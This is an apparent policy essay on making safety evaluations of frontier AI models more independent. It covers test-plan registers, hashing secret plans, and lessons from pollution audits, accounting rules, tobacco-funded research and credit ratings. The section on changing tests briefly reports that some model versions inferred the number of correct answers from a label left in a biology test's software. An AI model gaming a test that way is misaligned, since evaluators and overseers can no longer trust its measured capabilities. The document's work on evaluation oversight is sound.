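If q is 20%, a single version misses the danger 20% of the time, but with five versions the chance P that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A lab could then publish only the version that found nothing, without stating anything false. The actual figure would be lower because real versions of a test resemble one another, but readers can't allow for the problem unless they know the other four exist. The register would therefore have to cover every test whose result managers consider in a release decision. If filing were optional, labs could run their tests informally first and register only the promising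 ones.

### Secrecy, speed and changing tests

Some test plans are too dangerous to publish, and competitors could infer from even a list of planned tests that a new model is coming. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a lab may want to withhold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

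That table suggests a way to register a secret test. The public entry would give the subject, date, evaluator and funder, while a regulator held the full plan. If a lab did not trust the regulator, it could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan's text. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but once the lab reveals the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed. The hash proves only that a plan existed. A lab could file ten secret plans with different thresholds and later reveal the most flattering, so the register would have to show how many plans the lab had filed, and the lab would have to account for each one.

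Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio took 18 days to go from first access to GPT-6.2 Astra to a final report, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and OpenAI released the model four days later. A registration process that took weeks would use up the testing time. But evaluators reuse many of their tests, so they could register a standard method once and add a short entry for each model. An entry would also show which results were still missing on the day of release. The UK's AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. With a register, customers could have known at launch that those results were coming.

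Changes to tests are the hardest problem, because many of them are improvements. OpenAI retired a biology test after noticing that some versions of its models had inferred the number of correct answers from a label left in the test software. A binding promise to use that test would have kept it in use despite the flaw. OpenAI also describes the thresholds on several of its newer biology tests as preliminary and expects to revise them. Medical registers handle such changes with dated amendments that leave the original plan visible, and an AI register could do the same. Readers could then see whether a lab raised a threshold before testing or after a model had crossed it.

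The model can also change. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with some outer safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests to help biological orders slip past safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a safer variant that refused every time. A good register would record both results. With GPT-5.5, the timing was worse. The UK institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, so readers had to take OpenAI's word that its fix had worked, a problem criticized in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that each audit state the conditions under which it stops being valid. A register could apply this idea by tying every result to one version of the model and its safeguards.

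Some of the most valuable tests can't be planned far ahead. The UK institute designed its simulation for GPT-6 Astra after models had attacked real open-source software. A strict rule against unregistered tests would suppress alarming findings as well as convenient ones, so evaluators should remain free to investigate surprises like those attacks and publish what they find, marked as unplanned.

Labs could file their plans with a university or a standards body before any law requires it, but experience in medicine suggests that voluntary registration would need checking. Before journals refused to publish unregistered trials, many researchers did not register theirs, and even afterwards most of the trials the Oxford team examined departed from their plans. An AI register would need a penalty larger than 12 minutes of a lab's revenue, and staff to compare each plan with the eventual system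 card.

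## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

The best evidence that auditors report more honestly when a company neither chooses nor pays them comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and changed the audit rules for about half of 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Other fields have tried parts of the same idea, but their evidence is weaker.

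### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in the 1990s, after farmers sued the state over factory waste in an irrigation canal. Heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent the measurements to the factory and the regulator. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial. Some auditors therefore probably skipped some of the measurements.

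The trial made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
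4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some factories that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of the factories just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

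Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points. The new rules cut that by 23 points, to about 5. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Firms that did so reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

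About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.40. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports reduced pollution because factories expected the regulator to act on the highest readings.

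### Why nobody knows which change worked

The trial can't separate the effect of random assignment from those of the fee, the re-checks or the accuracy pay, because every factory under the new rules got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues did not have enough factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without re-checks, auditors might just have kept a higher fee or passed it back to the factory as a kickback. Re-checks without random assignment would have left auditors with a reason to be lenient, because factories could still hire the most lenient ones.

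The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it started, reported pollution at the factories under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the earlier trend and to the other factories. This is consistent with the bonus improving reporting, but something else could have changed at the start of the second year. The bonus formula was also flawed because it averaged an auditor's errors across pollutants, so overstating one could offset understating another.

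Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, but needed the court's consent, which came in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to factories, which still pay for the audit but can't negotiate the price. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that the new guidelines also required auditors to have their work double-checked. But 3ie, which funds research on development policy and had supported the trial, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and nobody was repeating measurements at the factories. The trial's results therefore may not apply to Gujarat's current system. 3ie adds that two other states consulted on similar schemes and changed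 nothing.

### Random assignment and re-checks for AI

AI evaluators could work under similar rules. A fund would pick an evaluator at random from those qualified for a particular test, pay it a flat fee that covered thorough work, and hire a second team to repeat some of that work. The evaluator's findings would then not affect its chance of testing the same lab's next model.

Re-checks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat, because AI evaluators do fewer tests. If the colleges had a 20% chance of repeating each measurement, independently of the others, an auditor who falsified ten had a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of having at least one repeated. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that tested three models a year and falsified all three results would face only a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance. To raise that to 89%, the fund would have to repeat about half the tests.

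A second AI test would also be less conclusive than the re-checks in Gujarat. The colleges there measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large gap between readings pointed to a false report. Two AI teams could agree because both had used a method too weak to find the danger, so re-checks would be better at catching invented or careless results than at catching missed dangers. The Gujarat regulator could also shut the factory, while American AI labs still largely decide for themselves whether to act on an evaluator's findings.

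### A research institute with two paymasters

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry jointly set up the Health Effects Institute to study air pollution, because they wanted research that both could trust. The head of the EPA and the industry sponsors must both accept the institute's board. The board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. One selects research projects by competition and the other reviews the results. The institute publishes all results, favourable or not. According to an older EPA page, the agency provided half of the core funding and 28 makers or sellers of vehicles and engines provided the rest.

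The institute's best-known test was a dispute over the Harvard Six Cities Study, which had linked air pollution to early death. The researchers would not release the health records of their 8,111 participants, and rules that relied on the study would be expensive for power plants. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts that critics accused the researchers of using "secret science". The institute also agreed to examine a larger study by the American Cancer Society. According to EPA, the request came from the agency, Congress and industry together.

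An outside team, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues, got access to the original data. For *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, they audited a sample of the records and recalculated the results, then tried other statistical methods. They reproduced the main result, a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, but found that the Harvard team had left out some follow-up data, including 14 deaths. They also found complications in the American Cancer Society data, including a link between deaths and another pollutant, sulphur dioxide.

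Companies thus helped pay for work that supported a case for regulation. The episode doesn't prove that the institute's structure affected the result, since the original study may have been right and any competent team might have confirmed it. But few people could have checked the disputed study without the confidential records, and the institute arranged access to them on terms both sides accepted.

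A similar institute could re-examine a disputed AI safety test without publishing the lab's secrets, but it would probably be too slow to help with most release decisions. The air pollution dispute peaked in 1997, and the reanalysis came out in July 2000. Choosing the sponsors would also be harder. The EPA and the carmakers often wanted opposite answers, so neither could easily steer the research. A government that wanted its country's AI industry to grow quickly might want the same reassuring answers as the labs, and splitting the funding equally between them would then provide little balance.

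### The tobacco industry's research council

Cigarette companies had pooled their research money a generation earlier, with much worse results. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the main American tobacco companies announced a joint research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. A board of outside scientists reviewed grants to university researchers, and no researcher depended on a single company. But many grants funded general research on disease that was unlikely to settle whether cigarettes caused it. Industry lawyers also chose "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board and could help the companies in court. The council closed after legal settlements in 1998. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had used it in a scheme to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

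*What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe About the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey of the council's grant holders. More than 90% of those who answered agreed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. The council could pay honest scientists for sound work and still serve the industry, because it influenced which questions they studied and could point to their research as a sign that the dangers of smoking were still in question.

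Pooling the money stops an evaluator from depending on any one company, but it doesn't remove the interests that all the companies share. A fund that AI labs ran together might pay for excellent tests of coding errors but few tests that could delay a release. The Health Effects Institute differed from the tobacco council in three ways that would matter for an AI fund: it had a sponsor from outside the industry, its scientists chose the projects, and it published every result.

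### Limits on fees from one client

Accounting rules also limit how much an auditor can depend on one client. In Britain, an audit firm generally can't keep a listed company as a client if that company regularly provides more than 10% of the firm's income. The limit for other clients is 15%. The international ethics code for accountants also sets a 15% threshold for public-interest companies. If a client exceeds that threshold two years in a row, another accountant must review the audit, and after five years the firm must normally give up the client.

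An AI evaluator could break these limits without favouring any lab. If its only clients are six frontier labs that each pay the same, each provides 1/6 of its income, or about 17%. To comply, it would need money from elsewhere. With a fee F from each lab and other income O, each lab's share is

share = F / (6F + O)

If each of the six labs pays $2 million, the evaluator needs $1.3 million of other income to bring each lab's share down to 15%, and $8 million to bring it down to 10%. Under the stricter limit, 40% of its income would have to come from outside the six labs. Governments, charities or companies that use AI could provide it. The labs' partners could too, but a payment from Amazon would do little to make an evaluator more independent of Anthropic. Accounting rules usually treat companies as one client only if one controls the other, so Anthropic and Google would probably count as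 two clients even though Google owns part of Anthropic.

It is also unclear how much such limits achieve. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, about 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so neither limit would have applied. Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office, which handled the account. The studies of American auditors described earlier found no sign that offices were more lenient with their largest clients, although auditors in China were more lenient with theirs until the late 1990s. A limit for AI evaluators would at least show outsiders how much an evaluator depended on each lab, and it would be more useful if it also applied to the team doing the work.

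### Bans on consulting

More than half of what Enron paid Andersen was for services other than the audit. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors of public companies from selling them services such as bookkeeping, the design of financial software and internal auditing. Without the ban, an auditor would have to judge any accounting system it had designed for a client, and might audit the accounts leniently to protect a larger consulting contract.

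The evidence on whether consulting made auditors lenient is mixed. *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, a possible sign of manipulation. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) argued that this result depended on how the earlier study had measured fees and adjusted for company performance. Still, banning auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit has little downside when those companies can buy it from another firm.

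Kalkar and colleagues would apply the same rule to AI, so that an organisation that checked a lab's models could not sell the lab advice or repairs. Accenture would have difficulty meeting this rule because it has both an evaluation practice with Anthropic and a joint business group with the lab, announced in December 2025, to help companies adopt Claude. If an unfavourable evaluation hurt Claude's sales, Accenture's consultants would lose work too. But a strict ban could waste useful knowledge, since the people who find a flaw often know best how to fix it. An evaluator could describe the flaw and what evidence would show that the lab had fixed it, and leave the repair to somebody else.

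### Auditor rotation

American law makes the partner in charge of a public company's audit step aside after five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked Congress to make companies change audit firms too. The European Union generally requires a new audit firm after ten years, with some extensions.

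Studies of rotation point in different directions:

- In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors made more corrections to a company's accounts in a partner's last year before a compulsory change and in the successor's first. A partner may be more careful when somebody else is about to see the files.
- In Italy, where companies have had to change firms for decades, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of the audited accounts was lower in the first three years after a change.
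- In the United States, Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), in *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings*, linked longer relationships to less extreme accounting choices. Companies there decide for themselves when to change auditors, so the link may not be causal.

Rotation can't stop a company from picking a lenient replacement. Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three years with a factory and still produced false reports on a large scale. The factory chose each new auditor, so a reputation for leniency remained valuable.

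Changing AI evaluators often would use up a lot of testing time, because each new one has to learn the lab's systems. Suppose an evaluator gets 10 days with each model and needs 4 days to learn the lab's tools. An evaluator that tests only one model loses 40% of its time this way, while one that tests three in a row loses 4 days out of 30, or 13%. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. A lab's new evaluator could also receive its predecessor's notes, which might encourage the kind of care that Lennox and colleagues found in China.

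### The plan to assign credit raters

Congress came close to taking the choice of evaluator away from bond issuers. Credit rating agencies had given top grades to many of the mortgage bonds that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and issuers could shop around for the agency with the most generous grade. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Democrat Al Franken and Republican Roger Wicker. Under it, a new board under the SEC would have assigned an agency to give each complex bond its first rating, though issuers could still have bought more ratings.

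In the final Dodd-Frank Act, negotiators replaced the proposal with a requirement that the SEC study the idea. The SEC published its study in December 2012 but did not adopt an assignment system. Critics argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. The board would also have needed a way to tell good agencies from bad ones, which is difficult when a bond may take years to fail.

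The case for the proposal was fairly strong. Standard and Poor's had raised its ratings after it began charging issuers. Duflo and colleagues also cite a later study of a single agency, in which the staff who monitored existing ratings of complex bonds judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side. A milder reform did take effect in 2008, when New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge upfront for their work. An agency could then earn something even if the issuer disliked its preliminary view and went elsewhere. AI labs could likewise pay evaluators in advance and name every evaluator that began a test, so that outsiders could see if a lab dropped one.

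A board that assigned AI evaluators might find their work even harder to judge, because a danger they miss may never be discovered. The board would have to rely more on repeated tests and on how well each evaluator explained its methods.

### Proposals for AI

In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a common fund to pay for independent assessments of AI. Companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at about $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. The plan is voluntary, and the labs' Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money. Tlaie worked at SaferAI, which could benefit from such a fund.

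A levy on capital spending would also miss much of Anthropic's spending, because the company rents most of its computing. If the levy covered computing contracts as well, a 0.05% rate would raise about $35 million from the $69.8 billion in commitments that Anthropic faced over the following 12 months.

Kalkar and colleagues want the levy to be compulsory. They cite the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users can post. A trust pays the board's members, but the trust depends on Meta to keep refilling it. Under their plan for AI, one body would license evaluators (independent verification organisations), and a separately governed fund would hire them. Evaluators would bid by submitting test plans, and a committee would choose among them by expertise, conflicts of interest and the quality of their past work. A lab could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict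 but could not pick a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the lab nor the first evaluator could block. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations in the evaluation business, so they too have an interest in its growth.

This plan differs from the Gujarat trial in two ways. First, a committee would choose evaluators on merit instead of by random draw. That lets it match evaluators to difficult tests, but it also gives labs someone to lobby. Second, Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for finding more failures. That avoids rewarding alarmism, but it leaves out accuracy pay, the one part of the trial with some separate evidence behind it.

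Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that would set standards with government approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms and gets its money from compulsory fees on public companies and stockbrokers. That board can punish bad audits, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A similar body for AI would make leniency riskier for auditors, but they would still depend on the labs they audit for work.

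### What the law requires so far

American lawmakers have taken up licensing more readily than pooled funding. The table shows the main measures and their status in October 2026, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate verification organisations that show expertise and independence, but doesn't require labs to use them | Enacted September 2026 |
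| Connecticut HB 5222 | Creates a pilot with up to five approved organisations, which companies can use voluntarily | Enacted May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large labs to have a yearly audit by competent, financially independent auditors | Enacted July 2026, with audits from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Would create a voluntary licence that the state could withdraw if an organisation lost its independence | Introduced December 2025 |
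| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Would require very large labs to have an assessment every six months by an organisation with a federal licence | Introduced July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Would set up twice-yearly audits by licensed organisations and override some state laws | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

None of these laws yet requires a lab to hire an outside evaluator; the Illinois requirement begins in 2028. No provision in the table creates a common fund or takes the choice of evaluator away from the lab. Illinois requires the auditor to be financially independent, but an auditor with no other tie to the lab would still depend on it for the next year's contract.

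Two of the measures could make leniency more attractive. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit, which makes favourable reports, and evaluators known for writing them, more valuable. The Great American AI Act would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might persuade more of them to take on risky work, but one of the most likely reasons American auditors resist their largest clients is that they fear being sued.

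### Government testing

A government could also test the models itself and charge the labs for it. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, but they can't choose the reviewers or take an application to a rival regulator. But the companies still design and pay for most of the trials that the FDA reviews, so this arrangement doesn't remove the sponsorship effect.

Fees can also come with conditions. The 1992 law set deadlines for the FDA's decisions in return for the money. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data, and difficult cases may take until the deadline anyway. Still, an AI testing agency that relied on fees could face similar time pressure if the labs bargained for fast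 reviews.

Government testing in Britain and the United States still depends on labs' voluntary cooperation. Under the Great American AI Act, a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license private organisations to do most of the checking.

### Experts, security, politics and cost

Any of these systems would need more qualified evaluators than exist today. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of people, many of them current or former lab staff and contractors, who often share the labs' views about which risks matter. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further. Suppose 20 people could run a serious test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but 8 own shares in a lab and another 4 have recently worked for one. The remaining 8 are perhaps enough for two teams, so random assignment would have only two options. Lawmakers could phase in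 the rules as more people train, starting with the tests that several teams can already run.

Labs also worry that someone could steal their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model without its safeguards. A lab can now turn away an evaluator whose security it doubts, which would be harder if a fund chose the evaluator. But many tests only require sending the model questions, and evaluators can do more sensitive work on the lab's own computers. Kalkar and colleagues would have the licensing body check each evaluator's security and an arbitrator settle disputes over access. If the evaluator still couldn't see enough, it could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the lab would gain little by withholding information.

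Political pressure is harder to guard against. Officials with the power to license or assign evaluators might use it to favour one lab or to punish another they were in dispute with, as the US government has been with Anthropic. An evaluator that no longer depended on labs for business might still fear losing its licence. The Health Effects Institute's structure partly addresses this problem, because neither the government nor the industry could choose its board alone. Fixed terms and published rules for assigning work would also help, though a determined government could change the rules.

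The direct cost of evaluation would be small for the largest labs. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the Gujarat reforms at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. A $35 million levy on Anthropic would equal about 0.1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Delaying a release to wait for an evaluator could cost much more, but a fund could avoid much of that cost by assigning the evaluator while the lab was still training the model.
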